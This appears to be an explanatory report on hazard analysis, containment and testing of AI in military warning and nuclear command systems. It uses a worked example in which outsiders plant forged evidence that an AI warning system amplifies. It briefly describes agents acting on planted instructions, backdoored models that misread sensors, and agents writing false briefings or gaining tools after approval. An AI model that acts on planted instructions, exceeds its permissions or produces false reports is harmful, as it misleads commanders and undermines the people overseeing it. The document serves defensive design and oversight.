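In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency was about to deploy and field-test the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. The system combined radars, ships, command centres and interceptors, many of which had been separate programmes. Each programme had done its own safety work, but none had studied the interactions created by connecting them. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the agency used STPA to look for ways the combined system could launch an interceptor by mistake. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for Safeware, an engineering firm.

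The team filled in a worksheet for every control action, using the four kinds of error as prompts. For each possible error, they checked requirements, designs and test records to see whether the real system allowed it. Pereira and colleagues illustrate the results with a fictional interceptor system, in which a computer sends a "fire enable" command that makes a launch station accept launch instructions it would otherwise reject. Sending this command when there is no threat brings the system closer to an inadvertent launch. Failing to send it keeps the interceptor on the ground, which may be a military problem but doesn't cause an inadvertent launch.

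They found two ways for this to happen. The computer was supposed to send the command only if an operator had cleared the weapons to fire and the system was following at least one active track. Operators could choose the rules for when a track became inactive, such as after a period without radar contact. If they switched off all the rules, old tracks stayed active forever, and one mistaken entry by an operator would enable the launch station even if nothing was in the sky.

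The second problem arose in tests with a simulated interceptor. An earlier hazard analysis had shown that a test command could reach a real interceptor, so the launch station now reported whether it was connected to a real or a simulated one. If the connection changed, the computer warned the operator. But the report took a moment to arrive, and until it did, the computer could still send a test command to a live launch station.

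In a third scenario Leveson describes from the same work, the system identifies a threat and sends "fire enable", then recognises the object as friendly and sends "fire disable". The two commands travel over different channels, so if the enable command is delayed, it can arrive last and leave the station enabled. As in the first two scenarios, this can happen without any component failing. The analysis wasn't about outsiders, but this scenario is the most worrying of the three if an outsider is involved, because someone who could slow one channel by partial jamming could reverse the order of two genuine commands.

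Pereira and colleagues report that the work had a clear end point, reached once the team had examined every control action. The agency's managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan remedies for the others. Possible remedies included changes to hardware, software and test procedures, and workarounds for operators. Pereira and colleagues do not report how many people did the work, how long it took or which parts of the real system the agency changed. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) adds that the analysis found paths to an inadvertent launch that all the earlier analyses had missed.

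### A worked example: warning of an attack by State A

State B uses an AI system that reads radar tracks, satellite images, intercepted messages, purchased data and public posts. It warns officers when State A appears to be preparing a strike. A third actor can plant evidence in some of these sources. State B wants to prevent three losses:

- L1: State B uses force against a state that did not attack.
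- L2: State B does not respond to a real attack.
- L3: State B's authorised commanders lose control of its forces.

"A third actor plants a forged report" is not a hazard in this analysis. State B can't control what outsiders do, just as the designers of a nuclear power station can't control the wind. The hazards have to be states that B can prevent:

- H1: B's forces are preparing to strike A on evidence that one outsider could have faked. This could lead to L1.
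- H2: B's forces are unready although B's own system holds evidence of a real attack. This could lead to L2.
- H3: B's forces are following an order that no authorised commander currently intends. This could lead to any of the three losses.

As with the launcher on the target list, H1 applies even if the threat turns out to be real.

The control structure has four levels above the forces themselves.

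| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| National leader | Authorises force; limits how far the commander may raise the alert | The commander's assessment; messages from State A on the hotline |
| Commander | Raises the alert; lowers it; orders an authorised strike | The warning officers' assessment; reports from the forces |
| Warning officers | Send a sensor to check a report; shut off a doubtful source | The AI's warnings; the original sensor data |
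| AI system | Selects the reports that officers see; requests more data about a place | Radar, images, intercepts, purchased data and public posts |

The AI has no authority over the officers, so its warnings count as feedback, but its selection of reports is a control action. Including that action in the diagram makes the analysts ask what happens when the AI leaves out a report, which they might not ask if they treated the AI as just another sensor.

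The table contains nine control actions, so the analysts have 36 questions to answer. The four about raising the alert produce these unsafe actions:

| Kind | Unsafe action | How a third actor could cause it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The commander does not raise the alert while A prepares a real strike | Weeks of planted alarms have taught the staff to dismiss warnings | H2 |
| Unsafe when given | The commander raises the alert on evidence that one outsider could have faked | One forgery arrives through several feeds | H1 |
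| Wrong time or order | The order to raise the alert reaches a base after the order that cancels it | Weak jamming delays one of two links | H3 |
| Stopped too soon | The commander lowers the alert while A's preparations continue | A forged message says that an ally has confirmed a false alarm | H2 |

In one possible causal scenario for the second row, an outsider posts forged satellite images of A's missile launchers leaving their base. Two data companies copy the images and sell them on. The AI counts them as three sources and moves the warning to the top of the list. The officers see three sources that agree, and the original sensor data don't contradict them because none of B's satellites has passed over the base that day. The commander has 20 minutes to decide and raises the alert. A's satellites then photograph B's bombers with weapons loaded, which gives A a real reason for alarm.

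The analysts also have to ask how a safe decision could be made but not followed. For example, the commander might decide to wait for a satellite pass, but an air base that receives the AI's warnings directly might send its crews to their aircraft anyway.

The analysts can derive six safety constraints from these scenarios. The time limits are invented, and State B would have to set its own based on how quickly an attack could arrive.

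| Safety constraint | Hazard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SC1: B must not visibly prepare to strike on evidence that one outsider could have faked. | H1 | In an exercise, plant one false report and copy it into five feeds. The alert must stay where it is. |
| SC2: Any attack signal from a warning sensor must reach an officer within 60 seconds, whatever the AI's assessment. | H2 | Inject simulated attack signals while the AI is set to ignore them, and time their arrival. |
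| SC3: When officers reject a source, everyone who received a warning based on it must be told within five minutes. | H1 | Declare a source false halfway through an exercise. Count who receives the correction and which orders still depend on the source. |
| SC4: Forces must follow only the newest authenticated order from an authorised commander. | H3 | Deliver genuine orders late and in the wrong sequence, add a forged order, and send an AI warning straight to a base. |
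| SC5: Losing contact must not increase anyone's authority to use force. | H3 | Cut a unit's links without notice and compare its actions with its written instructions. |
| SC6: B must not lower an alert on weaker evidence than it needs to raise one. | H2 | Send a forged all-clear while a simulated attack continues. |

None of these constraints specifies a technology. Designers might satisfy SC1 with extra sensors, better records of where data came from or a rule about who must agree, and each choice needs its own evidence that it works.

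A constraint that reduces one risk can also increase another. If a real attack begins by destroying all but one of B's sensors, SC1 could delay B's preparations until it is too late. State B can reduce this risk by allowing steps that A couldn't mistake for an attack, such as moving leaders to shelter, testing communications and calling A. SC6 can prolong an alert that began by mistake. STPA can't determine how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce another, but analysts can use it to identify these conflicts long before a crisis, so that the national leader makes the choice instead of a duty officer.

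### Objections to STPA

The results depend on the people who draw the diagram. Even if the team examines every control action on the diagram, it can miss actions that the diagram leaves out. If State B's analysts omit the company that sells it satellite images, they won't ask about that company's passwords, and an outsider has every reason to look for such gaps. Pereira and colleagues reply that older methods offer even less help. In a fault tree, for example, engineers work backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it, relying only on their own experience to decide which events to include. STPA's worksheets at least prompt them to consider each possibility.

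Drawing the hazard analysis diagram requires people who know how the whole organisation works. Müller and colleagues argue that researchers neglect the integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and mediate between the system's developers and users. Developers may not know what an officer does with a warning, and officers may not know how the software counts sources, so integrators should help to draw the diagram. A second team could draw its own diagram without seeing the first, and any differences between the two would show which parts to recheck.

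STPA also doesn't rank its findings by likelihood, which is a problem for a programme that can fix only ten problems out of a hundred. Leveson and Thomas answer that analysts can trace every finding to a loss and rank the losses. That helps little when half the findings lead to the same loss, nuclear war. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT thesis, criticises the Pentagon's risk matrix and ranks findings by how effective the available remedies are. For deliberate interference, engineers could also consider how many separate obstacles an outsider would have to overcome. A hazard that one forged post could cause should come before one that requires a forged post, a jammed link and a stolen code. Ranking hazards this way still takes judgement, but engineers don't have to guess how often an unknown person will attack.

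The evidence that STPA outperforms older methods comes largely from its developers. Leveson acknowledges in her 2011 book that there had been few formal comparisons. In the most careful one, engineers from MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft that already had a fault-tree analysis reviewed by NASA. They found every cause in the fault trees, as well as others involving software and human error. In a looser comparison, STPA identified all the risks NASA had listed for one of its own programmes, and some others. Leveson notes that NASA might have considered the additional risks and dropped them.

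By 2018 Leveson and Thomas were reporting that STPA had found more causes than the traditional methods in every comparison, at much lower cost. In a presentation, Leveson put the saving at "orders of magnitude". Finding more causes helps only if they are real and somebody removes them, and these comparisons did not measure how many accidents were prevented. The missile defence findings are more persuasive than the totals because an engineer can follow each path to a launch and see that it could happen. A headquarters rarely has to choose between STPA and the military standard. Leveson says STPA complies with MIL-STD-882E, so a programme can use it to find hazards and still meet its contract.

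AI adds a further difficulty because its behaviour can change after the analysis. A new model may weigh evidence differently, and an agent that plans its own steps may take an action that isn't on the diagram. Leveson herself wrote in 2019 that nobody could make AI trustworthy enough for nuclear command, even with the new methods of analysis, and that designers should not use it there. Even if she is right, STPA can still show where AI would affect a nuclear decision indirectly, as with the conventional image recognition that Shanahan described.

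For systems outside nuclear command, engineers can analyse what the AI has permission to do instead of what they expect it to do. If an agent is allowed to send messages to an air base, the diagram should include that action even if the agent has never sent one. Engineers can then ask what would happen if it sent the worst possible message at the worst possible time. STPA treats people in much the same way, since no one can fully specify their behaviour either.

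Engineers have begun to apply STPA to such systems. Crombie (2023) used it on software at the Aerospace Corporation. Two language-processing models in the software help to identify risks that could affect several of the corporation's customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base, and bring them to executives' attention. The software has a similar structure to a military warning system, since both read text and alert a person who decides what to do. The study is evidence that engineers can carry out the steps of STPA on language software, but nobody was trying to deceive the system.

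Pereira and colleagues recommend updating the diagrams and worksheets whenever the system changes. Missile defence had only occasional upgrades, but Maven and the Army's command network change far more often. A full analysis for every update would be impractical, but engineers should at least re-examine the control actions affected by any change to the model, its data sources or its permissions. If they can't keep up, the headquarters has to slow the updates or give the software fewer permissions.

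## System designs that limit what one deception can cause

A skilled forger will sometimes get past both the detectors and the reviewers, so designers also have to limit the harm one successful deception can cause. In the State B example, constraint SC1 forbids visible strike preparations based on evidence that one outsider could have faked, but it does not specify how to build a system that meets this requirement.

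### Two kinds of sensor

Before it retaliates, the United States wants two different kinds of sensor to confirm an incoming ballistic missile, as Richter and Tom (2026) explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Minutes later, the missile rises above the horizon of a ground radar, and the radar detects its echo. Sunlight on high clouds caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in 1983, but it could not have produced a radar echo.

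Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the alarms are independent, the chance that both sensors give one on the same day is 1 in 1,000,000, which means about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from something that also sets off the other, such as a bad software update. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If p is each sensor's chance of a false alarm and c is the shared portion, then:

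P(both) = cp + ((1 − c)p)² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

That is about 1 in 20,000, or roughly once every 55 years. Almost all of this risk comes from the shared causes, so a third sensor makes little difference if the same causes set off all three.

| False alarms with a shared cause | Chance that two sensors agree falsely | Chance that three sensors agree falsely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
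| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Reducing the share of false alarms that have a common cause from 5 to 1 per cent makes a double false alarm between four and five times rarer. A headquarters should therefore give its existing sensors separate software, power and communications before it buys a third sensor. Separation matters even more against an outsider, who will look for whatever the sensors share.

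*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a missile-warning instruction from 2011 that US Strategic Command may since have replaced. Sensor sites send each report over a fast link and a slower, tougher one. Software at the receiving end deletes the second copy so that one launch doesn't look like two. Duplicate reports from commercial data feeds need to be removed in the same way. But the same satellites and ground stations serve both nuclear and regional warning, so a fault or an intruder there could affect both. Under the instruction, two infrared satellites should also watch each region from different angles. This locates a missile much more accurately, but it is weak confirmation of a launch, because whatever resembles missile exhaust in one satellite's data may also resemble it in the other's.

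If two sensors each miss 1 real attack in 100, a rule that both must report an attack will miss about 2 in 100. Confirmation also takes minutes that a leader may not have, and some places have no second sensor. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor counted as "green" if it covered at least 75 per cent of the threat area, so up to a quarter could be uncovered. Hays notes that the closure of radars in Texas and Georgia has left the United States more exposed to missiles from the south. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American aerospace think tank, warned that ground radars could not track new low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to give warning. Where only one kind of sensor has coverage, the screen must show this to officers, because a forger will target a place where the rule is relaxed without their knowledge.

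Two good sensors also can't establish who fired a missile. If a third actor launched a real one from waters near State A, the satellite and the radar would both detect it correctly, but State B might still blame State A.

### One model reading both sensors

AI can remove the protection of a second sensor, even when both sensors work perfectly, by merging their measurements into one verdict. Richter and Tom describe studies by researchers linked to China's armed forces that use machine learning to do this with several sensors when judging whether a missile is coming. They think China probably lacks a two-sensor rule, but they infer this from published research and official writings because the procedures are secret. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American analysts. Saltini and colleagues expect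 AI to combine sensor data in American strategic warning too, to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation.

Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and can keep the system working if a sensor fails, but a single verdict hides disagreement between sensors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that an attack is under way. The satellite reports something so much like rocket exhaust that the model multiplies the odds by 1,000,000. The radar should be able to detect the missile by now but shows nothing, so the model divides the odds by 10. The odds are then 10 to 1, and the officer's screen shows a 91 per cent chance of attack. Any system that adds up evidence can produce such a result. An officer who saw "satellite: yes, radar: no" would know that the two-sensor rule had not been met.

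The model is also a shared cause of error, because a backdoor or a flaw in its training could make it misread both sensors at once. The chance of a double false alarm would then be the chance that the model is wrong.

The remedy is to assess each sensor separately, with its own software, and to treat the combined result as advice. Richter and Tom say that separate assessments would be a sign that China did keep a two-sensor rule. Two models trained on the same data could still share a flaw, so it would be safer if one assessment used no AI, only a fixed threshold for the strength of a radar echo. Shanahan warns that errors can spread between linked AI systems. In a warning system, they could spread through the satellite reports used to point the radar. Pointing the radar this way is harmless, but if its software also accepts a fainter echo because the satellite has reported a launch, the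 two assessments are no longer independent. Keeping them independent costs more and makes the system somewhat less sensitive to faint targets.

### Who may give the order

Specialists call the two halves of the always/never rule positive and negative control. Several measures for negative control, which prevents unauthorised use, would also help contain a deception.

Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a critical step alone. American forces routinely apply it when handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear guards use a three-person version, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). The rule protects well against a traitor or a careless mistake but poorly against planted false information, because two honest officers looking at the same false screen will probably agree. To stop a deception, the officers need to get their evidence by different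 routes.

A "two-action" rule sounds similar but is much weaker. The 2011 instruction requires an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a regional missile warning goes out. This guards against accidental presses. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action to save time, which can remove the safeguard when a false warning would do the most damage.

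A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the 1960s. Because a higher authority holds the code, a crew can't use the weapon just because a forger has convinced it that an attack is under way. Conventional forces could likewise require a code from a higher headquarters for strikes across a border, with each code valid for one target and a few hours. However, a crew whose communications are cut can't respond to a real attack, and the lock gives no protection if a forger deceives the person who holds the code.

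### Proving that an order is genuine

A crew has to know that an order came from an authorised commander. Saltini and colleagues quote General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, saying that forces must know that an order to shoot is authentic and also "know when to stop". An order to stand down therefore needs as much authentication as an order to fire.

The oldest method is a secret code that the sender and receiver share in advance. It works without a computer, but somebody has to deliver the codes and keep them safe. Digital signatures avoid the need to share a secret, because the key that checks a signature doesn't have to be secret.

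RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. The owner chooses primes p and q, publishes their product N and another number e, and keeps private a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, then d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To sign the message "4", the owner divides 4⁷ by 33 and takes the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by dividing 16³ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. But anyone who sees that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that d is 7. As *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains, a practical way to factor N therefore lets an attacker produce valid signatures even when the software has no flaws. Real keys are safe only because N is so large,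 with over 300 digits in a 1024-bit key.

RSA keys of 1024 bits are no longer large enough to be secure. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Two months earlier, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a different technique that was already practical against 1024-bit keys and lowered the estimated security of longer keys in some uses.

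Security specialists had already stopped recommending 1024-bit keys, and no public evidence shows that any state's nuclear orders depend on them. Old equipment is the more likely problem. A radio can stay in service for decades, and if its maker stored a 1024-bit key in permanent memory, a forger might be able to make it accept a fake software update.

Newer methods can fail too. HAWK is a candidate for a new generation of signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that a company researcher, working with an AI model, halved HAWK's effective key size. This reduces the work of an attack by much more than half. If breaking a key once took 2¹²⁸ steps, it would now take 2⁶⁴. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption, but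 that these were not an immediate threat to the public (Associated Press, *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, 2026).

Command equipment should let its owners replace a digital signature method without replacing the hardware. The most serious orders could carry two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. The second signature makes the message longer, so it takes more time to send over a slow emergency radio. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time inside the signed text. Otherwise, an outsider could record a genuine order and resend it later.

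AI should not decide whether an order is genuine. Hays quotes the US defence act for 2025, under which AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". Some specialists have suggested using AI to verify identities and signals. AI could help by flagging a message that looks odd despite a valid signature, but it should never be able to accept a message whose signature is invalid.

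Even perfect authentication doesn't help if the commander who signs the order has been deceived.

### Confining the AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists in nuclear policy and AI. It recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear command, such as launch authority. Participants knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding where else AI may be used. They discussed air gaps, which leave a computer with no network connection to others. An air gap is simple and strong, but people still have to bring in updates. Stuxnet is widely thought to have reached Iran's isolated centrifuges on a USB stick.

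Most command software can't do its job in isolation, so designers have to limit its connections rather than remove them. The basic rule is to give each program and person only the permissions that the task requires. If 40 applications, roughly the number in the US Army's new command network, could all write to one another, an error would have 40 × 39 = 1,560 direct paths. If each could write to only two others, there would be 80. Keeping permissions minimal is tedious, and they tend to grow, for example when staff grant an extra one for an exercise and forget to withdraw it.

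Shanahan observes that enforcing limits on what an advanced AI agent does is much harder than directing it towards a task. Permissions help because ordinary software outside the agent enforces them. An agent with no connection to an air base can't send the base a warning, even if someone plants an instruction to do so. But permissions don't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take, so an agent with permission to write briefings can still write a false one.

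Many networks check a user's password once and then accept that user's requests for the rest of the day. With continuous verification, often called "zero trust", the network checks the user, the device and the permission at every request. A stolen password then fails on an unknown computer, and an account that suddenly requests thousands of files can lose access at once. If an outsider disables the service that does the checking, honest officers may lose access, so units need short-lived local credentials for outages. Continuous verification also doesn't stop an honest officer on an approved device from passing on a forged report.

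A one-way data link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. Its direction determines what it protects. A link from a warning network to an AI system lets the AI read sensor data but not alter the network. A link from the internet into a secret network prevents leaks but does not block forged data. Because the sender gets no acknowledgement, it has to repeat messages in case some were lost.

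The most important separation is between the AI that proposes an action and the system that carries it out. Maven handles both on the same screen, which is quick, but one corrupted record can supply the target's coordinates for the whole sequence. A safer design would have a separate order system that accepts only a short form, checks the coordinates against a record the AI can't write to, and then requires an officer to sign. This is slower. Officers who have to retype the coordinates will make mistakes, so it would be better for the software to transfer the form and show any mismatch.

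Tamper-evident logs help staff find out afterwards what a deception affected. Each entry contains a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole of the previous entry. If an intruder alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recalculate every later entry, and the last fingerprint would still differ from a copy kept elsewhere. The log doesn't prevent deception, and it will preserve a report that was false when it arrived. But staff can use it to find which briefings and orders used that report and need correcting.

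### What a proof can cover

All this confinement depends on software, which may have flaws that let an intruder escape. Testing can't rule out such flaws, because even a program that reads only two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try. In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely and construct a mathematical proof that the code has it for every input the proof covers. A program then checks every step of the proof.

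The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls each program's access to memory and devices). Its developers proved that its code does what its specification says, and later that it can keep programs separate. The work took 20 person-years. In a US military research programme, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of hackers control of one part of its software. The hackers could not reach the flight controls from there. A command system needs similar containment, so that an intruder who takes over one component does not gain the rest.

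A proof about software covers only the property proved. Proving that a program can't crash with a memory error, for example, doesn't show that it calculates the right answers. No proof of this kind can establish that an AI's judgement is sound, because nobody can state precisely, in terms of radar tracks and intercepted messages, what it means for State A to be preparing an attack. A forged report will also pass through verified software unchanged. The most useful thing to verify is therefore the small program between the AI and the order system. Engineers could prove that this program lets no message from the AI through except as a completed form with a valid signature from an officer. Even this proof would assume that the hardware works and that the specification is right. Verified software would still let the AI edit the target list if the specification allowed it.

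### Acts that can wait

A forgery often has to survive for only an hour, so making irreversible acts wait can defeat it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on four things: the chance p that the alarm is real, the chance q that a check will expose a false one in time, the loss W from striking by mistake, and the extra loss D from waiting if the attack is real. It is better to wait if:

(1 − p) × q × W > p × D

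In the earlier example, a third actor had made an alarm only 8 per cent credible. If a check exposes half of all false alarms, waiting is better unless the loss from delay would be almost six times the loss from a mistaken strike. If the alarm is 90 per cent credible, waiting is better only if the loss from delay is less than about an eighteenth of the loss from a mistaken strike. Nobody can put real figures on these losses, but designers can use the formula to see what they can change. Forces that would survive an attack reduce D, the loss from delay. A satellite pass or a call to the rival raises q, the share of false alarms exposed. If no new evidence will arrive during the delay, q is zero and waiting achieves nothing.

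| Act | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltering troops from a short-range missile | Act on one sensor's report | The missile arrives within minutes, and a false alarm costs little |
| Correcting or withdrawing a warning | Act at once, if the correction is authenticated | Others may already be relying on the warning |
| Bombing a building | Wait for a fresh image | The building will still be there |
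| Loading weapons onto bombers | Wait for a second kind of sensor | The rival can see it and may respond |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Wait for as long as enough forces would survive | Nobody can undo it |

American regional commanders already make this distinction. Under a policy called "assured" warning, they prefer a fast report of a short-range missile to a slower, more certain one, and accept more false alarms. Hayes contrasts this with nuclear warning, where there is little room for error. The policy is sensible for troops who only have to take cover, but it becomes dangerous if a doubtful report reaches somebody who takes it for a confirmed one. The 2011 instruction lists confusing a regional missile with a strategic one among the errors to expect. Each warning should therefore carry a label showing how well it has been confirmed, and software should not be able to remove the label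 when it summarises the report.

AI might give leaders more time by assessing an attack faster. Shanahan notes that some nuclear decisions would allow days or weeks and others only minutes, so the benefit would vary widely. Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that governments can gain time in other ways, and wanted governments to compare the risks before choosing AI. Some feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would use up the time saved.

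An outsider can also exploit delay by sending State B doubtful alarms until every warning waits in a queue, which slows B's response to a real attack. A fixed delay is also easy to plan around, because a forger who knows that B waits 30 minutes can prepare evidence that lasts for 40. The rule should therefore specify what evidence ends the wait, and set a time limit only where inaction would be worse.

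### Sagan's objection

Every measure described so far adds something to the system, and additions can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to calls for many more guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less safe. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) explains Sagan's three reasons with examples from engineering.

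Redundant safeguards can fail in three ways. The first is a shared cause, where one event disables them all. A DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines so that it could lose one safely, but they ran through the same part of the fuselage, and one accident destroyed them all. The second is shirking, where people check less carefully because others are checking too. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though one crash can't prove it. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. A commander who knows that a second headquarters checks every target may approve doubtful ones.

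A safeguard can itself cause a false alarm. In 1980 the American warning centre constantly sent test messages to check its links to other headquarters. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty computer chip changed some of the zeros to twos, screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. The case also supports having independent sensors, because officers ended the alarm by checking with the sensor sites, which had detected nothing.

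Bunn accepts that these effects exist but replies that nobody has measured how strong they are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Bunn instead assumes that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level, and shows how much the result depends on this choice.

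| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard reduces it by 15% | Each extra guard reduces it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn finds this implausible, because experienced organisations around the world protect their sites with many guards. Under the milder assumptions, extra guards stop helping but do little damage. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show whether the reasoning is consistent, but not how real guards behave. Bunn wants evidence from exercises designed by people outside the guard force,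 since guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking.

Having more people can also help in ways that Sagan's example leaves out. Bunn points out that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor matters much less among 20 guards than among five. Similarly, a headquarters with only one officer on duty can't give two reviewers different evidence.

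Sagan's objection is therefore a good reason to choose safeguards selectively, though only a weak one for doing without them. It applies most strongly to duplicate safeguards, such as a third reviewer who sees the same screen as two colleagues and knows they have already approved the target. It applies much less to a radar that checks a satellite, because the radar works differently and can't shirk. Designers can reduce shirking among human reviewers by hiding each reviewer's decision from the others until all have answered. In a passage from one of his books, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that Cold War nuclear forces had done worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

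Norman adds that if a safeguard gets in the way of urgent work, the most dedicated staff will find a way around it, by propping open a locked door or writing down a long password. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking code of its Minuteman nuclear missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. A headquarters can look for workarounds like these by counting how often staff use emergency overrides on ordinary days. If overrides are common, the safeguard is blocking legitimate work, and designers should make it faster or replace it.

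## Testing, assurance and the rules for fielding

Before a command system goes into use, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards work well enough. Engineers set out the grounds for that decision in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. It contains claims about how the system will behave, evidence from tests, and reasons for treating the tests as a good guide to real use.

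In the State B example, the claim for constraint SC1 is that B's forces will not visibly prepare to strike on evidence that one outsider could have faked. Suppose the support for this claim is 50 exercises in which testers copied a forged report into five feeds and the alert level never changed. The argument must then include reasons to expect the same result in a real crisis. It might rest on the assumptions that the software will be the same, the officers will be no busier, and the real forger will be no more skilful than the testers. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the 50 results will still be true, but only of a system that B no longer uses.

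Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, find that the weak part of testing AI agents is the argument that they will behave the same way in the field. Staff can run every required test and still have little reason to expect this. The paper also separates testing from the decision to field a system. Testers produce data, and evaluators judge it against set criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement against military need, cost and schedule. This authority has to ask for the argument as well as the results, because it is the one that can refuse to field the system.

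### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing military AI, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system and found eight assumptions that AI agents weaken.

| What ordinary testing assumes | How an AI agent weakens it |
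|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | The agent puts together new combinations of actions |
| Testers can list the inputs in advance | The agent decides during the run which sources to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | The agent can gain tools, data sources and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step shapes the next, and memory carries over between runs |
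| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without a new software version |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
| A person can supervise the system and step in | The agent is fast, hard to understand and liable to change |

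The first assumption fails in the example of an agent that proposes where to send units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit", test one and assume the result holds for the other.

The paper infers these weaknesses from how agents work and from public descriptions of the testing methods. Nobody has yet measured how much each one distorts tests of a real command system, and classified programmes may already deal with some of them.

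### A picture of the sea that changes overnight

One of the paper's five scenarios concerns a group of warships. An agent combines reports from surface radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allies into one picture of the sea. When it finds a gap, it chooses which ship or aircraft to query.

This choice makes the agent hard to test. Suppose testers repeat a scenario in bad weather to see whether the picture gets worse. If the agent consults different sources in bad weather, the testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the change of sources caused the difference.

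The agent also maintains the picture of the situation when the watch changes. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensor reports, without marking which is which. No rule requires a new test, because the software has not changed.

As with the false harbour notice, an outsider could exploit this. If someone broadcasts a false ship track for one night, the system may still show the morning officer a destroyer that sensors no longer report. Tests that begin each run with an empty memory would not reveal this error.

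### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think the public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the system is safe". They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature.

| Claim | How testers could gather evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from a declared range of conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
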